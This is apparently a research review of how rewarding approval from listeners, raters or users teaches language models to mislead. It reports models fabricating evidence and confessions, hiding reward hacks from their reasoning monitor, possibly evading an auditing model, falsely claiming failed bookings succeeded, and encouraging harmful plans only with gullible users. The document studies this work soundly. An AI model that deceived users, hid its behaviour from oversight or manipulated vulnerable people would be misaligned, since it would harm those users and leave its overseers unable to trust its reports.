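| Remedy | When measured | Misaligned strategies, 4B model | Misaligned strategies, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Before RL | −6% | −14% |
| Guidance and the model's own clean examples | Before RL | −19% | −27% |
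| Guidance and GPT-5.4-mini's clean examples | Before RL | −45% | −16% |
| Guidance and penalty | After 200 steps of RL | −57% | −55% |
| Guidance, GPT-5.4-mini's examples and penalty | After 200 steps of RL | −72% | −61% |

The penalty made the models less persuasive. RL with guidance and the penalty increased the belief shift by 27% for the 4B model and 26% for the 8B model, compared with 76% and 132% for RL on belief alone with the plain prompt. Adding GPT-5.4-mini's examples raised the gains under the penalty to 31% and 49%. That combination gave both small models a balance between persuasion and misalignment comparable to that of GPT-5.4-mini and the larger GPT-5.5.

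Most of the improvement came from a drop in coercive strategies, while distortions of the facts proved harder to remove. One reason may be that the penalty applies only once per type of strategy, so the first fabrication in a game lowers the reward by 0.3 and later ones don't lower it further. If an invented confession raises the juror's belief by 0.4, the model's reward still rises. Penalizing every fabricated claim would close this gap.

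A model may also learn to hide its strategies from the auditing model, since the same auditor calculated the penalties and the published results. The human review offers some protection because it included transcripts from models halfway through penalty training, but 30 transcripts are too few to rule out occasional evasion. The pattern of results held when another company's model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, played the juror.

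Finally, Wei and colleagues trained the models to recognize fabrications while they were learning to persuade. The examples included real evidence, paraphrases of it, copies with one detail changed, and claims the models had invented. Detection became nearly perfect, but the number of misaligned strategies barely changed. Penalties reduced misaligned strategies without improving detection much. Failing to notice fabrications therefore can't be the main reason the models made them. Without a penalty, training still rewarded inventions that convinced the juror, even when the model could recognize them.

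### Selling products, winning votes and attracting readers

Training on the reactions of simulated audiences can have much smaller effects than the courtroom fabrication, which was an extreme result. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied three tasks in which two messages compete for an audience. A model wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, or social media posts from news articles. It was instructed to stay truthful and keep to the source.

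For each source, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini played 20 listeners with different invented biographies, who stayed fixed throughout. Each listener wrote down their thoughts and chose one message. They saw only the two messages, so a listener who read that a watch case was made of silicone could not know that the product description mentioned no material. A reward based on these choices is a reward on action in the sales and election tasks, where the choice stands for a purchase or a vote. For the posts, it is closer to a reward on approval.

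El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning discards the less popular message and trains the model to imitate the winner, including the reasoning that led to it. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict what each listener thought of the two messages, which is meant to teach it which parts of a message worked. They used both methods on Qwen and Llama models with 8 billion parameters and tested the trained models on 1,024 new sources per task.

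The table shows how often the trained model beat its untrained version, in percentage points above an even split. It also shows the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged for misrepresenting the product (sales) or spreading disinformation (elections and social media).

| Task | Model | Extra wins: rejection fine-tuning / text feedback | Flagged before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
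|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.1 / 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 6.3 / 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 2.4 / 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.2 / 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 5.4 / 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.8 / 2.4 | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

El and Zou report that models become less honest as they become more successful in these markets, but this varies by model. Llama's posts won more readers while containing less disinformation. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but sold hardly any better. The abstract obscures some of this variation by pairing numbers from different runs. For example, it sets a 4.9% gain in votes, from Llama with text feedback, beside a 22.3% rise in disinformation, from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning.

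The percentage increases also sound larger than they are when few messages were false to begin with. With text feedback, misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose by 14%, from about 23 to 27 pitches out of 1,024, which could easily be chance. The clearest increase is in Qwen's posts, where text feedback raised the number with disinformation from about 17 to 49. In one of them, an article's count of "at least 78" deaths in a bombing became 80.

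El and Zou repeated the experiments with listeners described by demographics (age, sex, education, income, and urban or rural residence) instead of biographies. The trained models again won more often. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% on average, and populist language in campaign statements, which El and Zou also count as misaligned, rose by 19%. But election disinformation did not change on average, and social media disinformation increased in only one of the four runs. So the choice of simulated audience partly determined whether the training made the model less accurate.

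The smaller effects are probably due largely to the training. El and Zou had listeners choose between two finished messages, then trained once on the winners. Wei and colleagues ran 100 rounds of RL, with a juror that explained after each argument what it still found unconvincing. Their prosecutors also fabricated about once per game before training, so the reward had far more fabrication to amplify.

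At least one of the gains carried over to people. El and Zou showed human raters pairs of sales pitches by Llama, one written before training and one after training with text feedback, and asked which made them more likely to buy the product. The raters chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, almost exactly the rate predicted from the simulated buyers. But the raters never received a product, so they couldn't discover a false claim and penalize the seller for it.

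### Scoring the listener's beliefs against the facts

To catch misleading omissions as well as false statements, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measure deception by its effect on the listener. They devised the tasks with the house seller and the nutritionist that Wei and colleagues later borrowed. A model estimates what the listener believes before and after the conversation, and the score is

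belief misalignment = (distance from the truth after − distance from the truth before) / number of speaker's messages

Suppose a house has no garage, but a buyer thinks it 50% likely that it has one. If the seller's single message raises this to 90%, the buyer's belief moves 0.4 further from the truth, so the message scores 0.4. The score is the same whether the seller claimed there was a garage or praised how easy it is to park. If the house does have a garage, the same change in belief scores −0.4. The published scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

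Twenty people rated 60 dialogues for deception. Their ratings correlated at 0.79 with belief misalignment, which compares the listener's beliefs with the facts, at 0.74 with how much those beliefs changed in either direction, and at 0.61 with a count of false statements. The small gap between the first two is only weak evidence that comparing beliefs with the facts brings a measure closer to people's judgments. The main argument for the comparison is logical, since a measure of change alone would count good teaching as deception.

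Abdulhai and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the house seller, rewarding it for low belief misalignment. The listener was a model given no reason to suspect the seller.

| Seller | Success at the task | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before instruction training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Llama after ordinary instruction training | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama trained to imitate filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
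| Llama trained with RL against misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Larger Llama (70B), told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.75 |

RL reduced misalignment by almost 78% compared with the ordinary instruction-trained model. The researchers say this did not significantly sacrifice performance, but task success fell by about a quarter. Imitating filtered dialogues halved misalignment with practically no loss in performance. Telling a model to be truthful was unreliable, since the 70B Llama had the worst score in the table.

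A reward for low misalignment still depends on the listener's response, but it favors accurate beliefs over convenient ones. It resembles the objective of the belief speaker in Sumers and colleagues' game. But the trainer must know the truth to calculate it. The researchers had written the list of the house's features themselves. A company training a sales assistant would need reliable facts about each product, and nobody has such a list for most political arguments.

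### How closely model listeners resemble people

Most of the evidence above comes from conversations with no human participants. The model listeners never learned from one game to the next, whereas real jurors would stop trusting a prosecutor they had caught forging a confession. El and Zou likewise expect that real audiences could use outside knowledge to penalize fabrications.

It is less clear that people would do better within a single conversation, since participants in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' experiments struggled to spot false claims. People and models differ more clearly in which arguments persuade them.

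In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) tested this with posts from ChangeMyView, a forum where people state an opinion, invite objections and mark the replies that change their mind. They assembled 3,016 pairs of replies, in which one reply had changed the poster's view and the other had not. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately. The models were wrong in 41% to 46% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

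Predicting one stranger's reaction is hard, and some replies may have failed only because the poster never read them properly. But the models' judgments matched one another considerably more than they matched people's, so the models seem to share a way of judging arguments that people don't. Success with a new model listener is therefore weaker evidence that a speaker can persuade people than it appears to be. The speakers trained by Cheng and You, and the prosecutors that faced DeepSeek's juror, could have learned what persuades models without learning what convinces people.

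Models and people both found longer replies and replies with links more persuasive. This shared preference may explain why El and Zou's sales pitches appealed to human raters even though their simulated buyer, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with people least of the eight models. But replies that introduced new material tended to persuade only people, while models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. Confident wording also helped persuade people but had no measurable effect on models. Models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility.

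A speaker trained on simulated listeners that overrate credibility may learn to invent experts and documents more often than it would with people. With human listeners, it might rely more on emotion or on sounding certain, which a count of false claims would miss. Even if a reward for persuasion encourages manipulation in both settings, the manipulation could therefore take a different form with people than it does in the simulations.

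*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a method that probes the listener model's beliefs during the conversation and uses them as a reward, instead of waiting for the final result. Speakers trained this way were more persuasive than those trained only on the outcome, including with listener models not used in their training. They learned to identify the listener's beliefs before trying to change them. But a more detailed reward ties the speaker more closely to a model's beliefs, so differences between the model and people matter more.

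For some uses, a model is the right listener to train on. El and Zou point out that AI agents may increasingly buy things on people's behalf, with one model writing the sales pitch and another deciding whether to accept it. Whether accurate pitches are profitable in such a market depends on how well the buying models hold on to correct beliefs under pressure.

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, on multiple-choice questions about knowledge and reasoning. The model answered 56% correctly before any persuasion. After three rounds of misleading arguments, it had abandoned half of its correct answers, and its accuracy had fallen to 27%. When the arguments supported the right answer instead, it gave up 85% of its wrong answers and reached 94%. Arguments for the right answer were more persuasive, but a speaker arguing for a wrong one would still have succeeded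 on about half the questions the model had first answered correctly.

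## Whether raters' approval teaches models to mislead: a disputed experiment

The prosecutors and sales models in the previous section were told to persuade someone. An ordinary chatbot only has to answer a question, but under RLHF a wrong answer that sounds right can still earn approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether rewarding approval makes models better at passing off wrong answers as correct, and concluded that it does. They presented their paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. In 2026 the same conference published a critique that blames much of the result on flaws in the training setup.

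### Correctness, ratings and the score used in training

Developers want models to give correct answers. Wen and colleagues represent this goal with a reward, R*, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Determining R* can take several experts with no time limit, so in practice developers rely on R_human, the judgment of a person with limited time. Training uses R_train, an automatic score, such as a reward model's, that imitates those judgments.

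Training raises R_train directly and affects R_human and R* only through it. If hurried people tend to accept answers that quote statistics, the automatic score will probably be higher for those answers too. A model that learns to add statistics then raises both R_train and R_human, while R* stays the same.

In most earlier examples of reward hacking, models earned high automatic scores for output that developers could easily see was bad. One summarization model, for instance, scored well with summaries that people could barely read. Wen and colleagues looked for a failure that people would miss, which they call "U-Sophistry". The U stands for unintended, to distinguish it from deception that researchers induce on purpose through prompts, training examples or specially designed rewards.

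### Two tasks with a time limit

In the reading task, the model answers a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,800 words) by choosing between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. It then argues for its choice. In the programming task, it writes a program to solve a problem. The program counts as correct if it passes every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

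The researchers trained two reward models for the reading task. They trained the task-specific one on data from an earlier study of debate, in which people judged arguments about such passages. They trained the general one on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter prompts and compare two models' answers.

Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model. In a pilot study, raters had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest of the supplied tests. This score correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as the verdicts correlated with one another (0.63) and better than true correctness did (0.49).

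The speakers were a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 for reading and a DeepSeek model of the same size for programming. Each first learned to imitate good examples, then went through RL.

The researchers hired 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the results of the reading task, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering to judge those of the programming task. They had dismissed applicants who were careless or simply agreed with the model. Reading raters had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Programming raters had ten minutes and could write tests and run the code. Raters earned more for correct verdicts, for example $3 instead of $1.50 in the reading task.

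The raters did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RL, so they could not learn to distrust the trained version in particular. The scoring rule that served as the listener during training was fixed, so it could not adapt to the model either.

### What changed after training

Approval rose in all three experiments, while correctness barely changed. The last column below covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after RL.

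| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' verdicts that were mistaken | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, raters did worse than chance. They also accepted more wrong answers with complete confidence. In the programming task, the increase in accepted wrong answers came mainly from raters who were 75% confident, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard.

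Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the experiment, made more mistakes judging the model after RL than before, so a few gullible raters can't explain the result. The raters didn't try less hard, either. Those on the reading task used their full three minutes in both conditions, and those on the programming task spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

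Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. These models became more accurate, and the rate at which raters accepted wrong answers rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. In the reading task, only the choice of answer earned a reward, so the models' arguments were generally unconvincing and raters often said they were unsure.

### What the misleading answers looked like

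The reading model fabricated evidence both before and after RL, but its fabrications became more convincing. Before RL, raters often found them nonsensical or irrelevant. One question asked what redirecting money toward open-access journals would do. The trained model defended the wrong answer with what looked like long quotations from the passage, including named researchers and figures for the gain to the British economy. The rater agreed because the "statement and statistics" supported the answer.

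Other arguments quoted real text selectively, which is harder to catch because a rater who looks up the quotation will find it. The trained model was also more consistent than the untrained one, which sometimes defended answer A and then drifted into supporting B, making its errors easier to spot.

The trained programming model wrote incorrect programs that passed all of a rater's own three to five tests, although it had never seen those tests. The untrained model's incorrect programs typically failed the first test. In one pair of incorrect programs, the trained model's program passed 27% of the supplied tests and the untrained model's passed 58%, but the rater caught only the untrained model's mistake.

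The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied more on tests. These programs contained fewer of the obvious errors that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

The programming result follows partly from the experiment's design. Wen and colleagues chose a reward that resembles raters' habits, and a model trained to pass easy tests will tend to pass the easy tests that raters write. The result is still informative about what happens when developers rely on quick checks, but it doesn't show that the model learned anything about people.

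### What the speaker and the reward model could not see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), who had originally wanted to build on the experiment, reran the reading task with the general reward model and the original code. As in the original, the reward model's score rose during training and accuracy fell slightly. However, each of their trained models gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the starting model that Wen and colleagues had published, which had not yet been through RL, chose B in 88.5% of cases, which the original researchers had not known.

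Chandna and colleagues found a likely cause in the code, which cut off each passage after 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Llama 2 can process 4,096 tokens, so its limits explain only part of the cut. They gave GPT-4o both versions of each passage, full and shortened, and asked whether the shortened one contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that it did not in 86% to 88% of cases. Its judgments aren't perfect, but it answered 92% to 95% of the questions correctly when it had the full passage.

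Both reward models received the question, the two options, and the speaker's choice and argument, but not the passage. Neither could check a quotation, so they had to score an argument by how it sounded.

Together, these problems remove most of the reward for being right. A speaker that cannot work out the answer will be right about half the time whichever letter it picks, and the reward model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The speaker can raise its score only by arguing more persuasively for its choice, for example with invented quotations.

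Chandna and colleagues complain that the paper mentions neither problem. An appendix table does leave the passage out of the reward models' inputs, but it also leaves it out of the speaker's inputs, even though the speaker received part of it. A reader could easily take the omission for shorthand.

They mainly object to the claim that the misleading behavior emerged from standard practice. They think a company that found these problems in its own training would treat them as serious bugs. If so, the experiment resembles the studies Wen and colleagues had set out to improve on, in which researchers induce deception with an artificial setup.

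### The repaired experiment

To test a sounder setup, Chandna and colleagues gave both the speaker and the general reward model the full passage. They replaced Llama 2 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 because the speaker now had to handle longer texts. They also had the speaker reason before choosing an answer, and they rewrote the reward model's instructions to describe a system that marks each quotation as verified or unverified.

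Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. The reward model's score also rose, so this time approval and correctness improved together.

Some of the gain may come from the speaker learning to finish its answers. A training curve in the paper's appendix starts at 36%, below the 50% expected from guessing, and the speaker sometimes ran out of space before it gave an answer. But a speaker that only learned to finish its answers would end up near 50%, so most of the rise above that level must come from choosing better answers.

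Chandna and colleagues then kept the new model and instructions but brought back the shortened passages and the reward model that could not see them. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which confirms that access to the passage matters a great deal. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return.

This second result weakens their claim that the reward hacking in the original training was entirely due to the missing text. If it were, removing the text again should have brought the hacking back. The older model or the original instructions must also have contributed, but the researchers did not test which.

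Their definition of reward hacking is also narrow because it excludes cases where the reward rises while accuracy stays flat. A speaker can still become much more convincing in such cases, as happened with the raters in Wen and colleagues' study.

The biggest gap is that nobody showed the repaired model's answers to people. The model is still wrong 28% of the time, and its wrong answers could be more convincing than before, less convincing or unchanged. Chandna and colleagues argue that a speaker would ordinarily have to exploit the reward model before it could exploit people. This makes a large effect on people less likely, but nobody has measured that effect.

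They also left out the task-specific reward model, although they expect it to have the same problems because it had no access to the passage during training or scoring. Each run took about three days on eight high-end processors, and their university budget was small.

The critics inspected the programming task but did not repair it. The code cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that raters struggled to read. These problems are milder than those in the reading task. In the first version of their critique, posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, the critics concede that it would be somewhat surprising if these problems accounted for most of the programming result.

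### The original researchers' reply

That version also includes a reply from the original researchers. They say they designed the flaws in the reward to imitate flawed supervision, and never prompted, trained or explicitly rewarded the models to deceive people. They argue that an exploitable reward doesn't make the resulting deception intentional, especially since the models fooled people who were not part of the training. They add that intent is a matter of degree.

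They reply that they shortened the passages because common RL software cuts off long texts and many companies lack the computing power to train on them in full. They also reply that a reward model without the article is a realistic stand-in for people with little time, who cannot check a long article against every answer. Human judges in the earlier debate study had not seen the passages either.

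Raters had three minutes with a passage that would take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Still, a rater can look up a suspicious quotation in three minutes. The judges in the debate study also had help, including a tool that confirmed whether quotations were genuine. The reward model could not look up quotations and had no such tool, so it was less able to check them than the people it stood in for.

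The answer about cut-off texts explains how the problem can arise in practice, but not why a developer would accept it. Training a model on questions it cannot answer wastes most of the training, and a developer that measured accuracy would see no improvement. But developers sometimes train models on problems that are too hard for the models, and they may not have the correct answers they would need to measure accuracy.

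### When neither side has the answer

Both sides' results are consistent with a narrower claim than the one in the original paper's title. Training on approval is most likely to make a model misleading when the model cannfind the right answer and the rater cannot recognize it, because the model can then improve only at sounding right. When the model can find the answer and the rater can check it, correct answers earn more approval, so training favors them.

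| What the speaker had | What scored it in training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the passage | A reward model without the passage | Accuracy flat, raters accept far more wrong answers |
| The full passage, newer model | A reward model with the passage and marked quotations | Accuracy up to 72%, no test on people |
| A shortened passage, newer model | A reward model without the passage | Accuracy near chance, original pattern absent, no test on people |
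| Most of the programming problem | Two easy tests | Accuracy barely changes, raters accept more wrong programs |

The programming task also fits this account, though less closely. The speaker usually had the full description, but only about 35% of its programs were correct before RL, so many problems were probably too hard for it. It could more easily learn to pass two simple tests than to solve the whole problem.

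The same account may explain why a lie detector did little better than chance on the RLHF models in Wen and colleagues' study. The detector, which reads a model's internal activity, had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that other researchers had trained to sabotage code. But it can't detect an error that the model's internal activity doesn't represent.

No one has tested a speaker that has the full passage with a reward model that does not, which is the combination that matters most for capable models. A speaker that can find the answer in the passage might tell the truth because true arguments are easier to make, or it might learn to invent quotations because they score better than real ones. Running the repaired code with the passage removed only from the reward model's input would help show which happens, particularly if human raters then judged the answers.

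The dispute also concerns raters developers recruit to judge answers. Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding models for their users' own ratings has led to misleading behavior in real products. The next section covers those cases.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical reason to expect trouble even when the speaker knows everything. It studies an AI system whose rater sees only some of the consequences of its actions. The rater forms a belief about what probably happened and prefers whichever run looks better on average under that belief. If what happened fully determines what the rater sees, RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns to maximize how good things look to the rater.

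Their example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose the installation works 60% of the time and a working program is worth 1. A failure with a visible error message is worth 0, because the user can fix it. A failure with a hidden error is worth −1, because the user finds out later and has to search for the cause. The rater sees a success message, an error message or an empty log.

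An assistant that shows its errors is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 on average, while one that hides them is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2.

But some installers print nothing when they succeed, so the rater cannot be sure what an empty log means. Suppose the rater thinks it means success 80% of the time. The rater would then value an empty log at 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. The assistant that hides errors would appear to be worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, so training will favor hiding errors.

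| Assistant and rater | True value | Value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Shows errors | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Hides errors, rater thinks 80% of empty logs mean success | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| Hides errors, rater thinks 40% do | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Hides errors, rater knows that it does | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With these numbers, hiding errors increases the assistant's reward whenever the rater thinks an empty log is more likely to mean success than failure, so the rater doesn't have to be very gullible. A rater who knew exactly how the assistant behaved would take every empty log as a failure and would value the assistant correctly. Lang and colleagues note that the problem disappears for such an ideal rater. Like the judge who knows what the prosecutor chose to investigate, this rater can't be misled on average. Real raters compare individual runs without this knowledge.

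A rater's suspicion can also lead training to favor worse behavior. Suppose a second program always installs correctly and prints nothing. A rater who thinks only 40% of empty logs mean success values this installation at 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The assistant can avoid this low rating by printing a thousand lines of progress reports, all of which may be true. If reading them lowers the value to the user by 0.1, the installation is worth 0.9, and the rater scores it at 0.9. Training will favor the long log, although the user would have been better off without it.

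Lang and colleagues call the first problem deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that if RLHF settles on a policy that is worse than the best available one, at least one of these problems must be present. The core of the argument is short. For any policy,

apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

The policy RLHF chooses looks at least as good to the rater as the best policy but is worth less. Both sides of the equation are therefore larger for the chosen policy, so the rater either overestimates more or underestimates less.

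A trainer who knew the rater's beliefs could try to correct for them. In the first example, the ratings reveal that an empty log is worth 0.6 to a rater who thinks it means success 80% of the time. If a silent success is worth a and a hidden failure b, then

0.8 × a + 0.2 × b = 0.6

This fits a = 1 and b = −1, but it also fits a = 0.75 and b = 0, in which case hiding an error would do no harm. If the trainer can assume that a silent success is worth as much as an announced one, a is 1 and the ambiguity disappears. Lang and colleagues show that in other cases no number of ratings can resolve the ambiguity. Their experiments with such corrections improved results, but the experiments were small and relied on knowing what the rater believed.

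Lang and colleagues' theory assumes that the AI sees everything that happens, whereas the speaker in the reading experiment had seen only a tenth of the passage. The theory therefore suggests that a poorly informed rater can be enough to make training reward deception. It does not predict how often this will happen, since that depends on the rater's beliefs and on what else the AI could do to look good. It also leaves out the case in which the AI itself tells the rater what happened, as a chatbot does, which gives the AI still more control over what the rater believes.

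### Penalizing what a model admits

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets developers see more of what happened. That advantage can disappear if training also rewards the reasoning for looking good. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them.

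Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports results from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of it in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the model by how often it mentioned hacking in its reasoning would have thought it was improving.

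In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them, though it comes from one pair of runs. Here an automatic training signal, not a person, gave the approval, but the incentive is the same as in the installation example, where hiding a failure earns more reward than showing it.

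Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) points out that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored higher on a test of this ability than any model current in October 2026. Cheng also notes that nobody knew this when Gemini 3.1 Pro was released, because the test did not exist yet. Google cites the accidental penalty as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

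## Models trained to please their users

In late April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that was far too eager to please, and withdrew it within days. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains model updates. A model first imitates good replies, then goes through RL with several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which rewards the model for user approval. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believes that this and other changes, each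 of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and two added signals favor the flattering reply by 0.15 and 0.1. With either added signal alone, the candid reply still scores higher. With both, the flattering reply scores 0.05 higher, and training starts to favor it.

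OpenAI had tested the update before release. The automated test results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. It had also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of replies and their usage. This trial was very unlikely to expose the problem because it measured the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update based on the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision.

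OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block releases over problems such as deception even when the user numbers look good. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the days after the withdrawal, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and says OpenAI will give long-term satisfaction more weight.

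ChatGPT's users know their own circumstances, but they often ask a question because they can't judge the answer. They could learn to distrust the model, and many complained, but ratings collected before they noticed the flattery could not reflect that. OpenAI does not report in either of its accounts how much accuracy or sycophancy changed. Several things also changed at once, and OpenAI says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. The incident is therefore clearer evidence that approval can mislead a developer than of what caused the flattery.

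### Training on simulated thumbs

Six months before the incident, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had isolated the effect of such ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had already gone through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers labeled the best-rated conversations thumbs up and the worst-rated thumbs down, then trained the model on both groups. They collected new conversations with the updated model and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising. For training they used KTO, which needs only a good or bad label for each reply, not a comparison between two.

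They built four settings in which they expected trouble:

| Setting | The user's situation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to do something harmful, such as use drugs | Support for the plan | To encourage the plan and leave out its dangers |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Not hearing about the error | To claim success or to talk the user out of the trip |
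| Advice on an action | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The good mood that follows if the user tries it | To leave out the risks so that more users try it |
| Political questions | Reveals an opinion in the question | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before this training, the model behaved well except in some cases where it gave advice on actions. The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. Williams and colleagues saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

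The booking task is the clearest case of deception. The model receives the tool's error message, but the user sees only what the model writes. Users tended to give bad ratings when they were told about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The incentive is the same as for the assistant that hides error messages, but here the model states something false instead of leaving a log empty. Instead of claiming success, the model sometimes questioned the trip, such as by mentioning the weather in New York, or carried on as if it had not yet tried to book.

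The simulated traveler could never discover the error at the airport, as a real one would, because each conversation lasted one or two turns and the next began with a new user. GPT-4o-mini measured accuracy by checking whether the model mentioned the error or lied about it.

### Singling out vulnerable users

Probably not everyone who talks to a chatbot about drugs wants encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy setting with two kinds of user. Some rewarded encouragement, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The others rewarded sound advice, and their descriptions suggested that they were independent. Even when only 2% of users were of the first kind, the model learned to encourage harmful plans with them while behaving properly with everyone else. It did the same when the descriptions did not call anyone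 gullible, so it could use other differences to tell the two groups apart.

Suppose 2% of users are gullible, and encouragement raises the rating by 0.5 with them and lowers it by 0.5 with everyone else. A model that encouraged everyone would lower its average rating by 0.48, so the reward would not favor doing so. A model that encouraged only the gullible users would raise its average by 0.01. Being rare does not protect these users once the model can recognize them, and a developer who watches the average rating would barely notice the change.

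Standard tests also failed to detect it. The model trained with 2% gullible users scored no differently on published benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language than it had before training. Even models trained only on gullible users often scored about the same as the original.

Paid raters are somewhat safer from this kind of targeting because a model usually has no information about who will rate its reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. When users rate replies themselves, their messages give the model a good deal of information about them.

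When the researchers let the trained model reason privately before answering, the reasoning rarely stopped it from giving the harmful reply. The reasoning almost always justified the reply as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. The training had not involved any written reasoning, so these justifications were a side effect of rewarding the replies. A developer who read the reasoning would often have seen what looked like concern for the user.

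### Which remedies helped

As a remedy, Williams and colleagues continued the safety training by mixing examples of harmless behavior into every round, up to 75% of the data. This hardly reduced the harmful behavior in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on the benchmarks. A developer who relied on those scores would have trusted the model more, even though it was about as dangerous as before.

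The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data, whatever their rating. They tried several versions of this filter, including one with a written list of principles and one that added the rejected conversations to the thumbs-down examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every case.

In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that a booking had succeeded, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behavior from borderline ones, which fell just below the filter's fixed threshold and were still rewarded.

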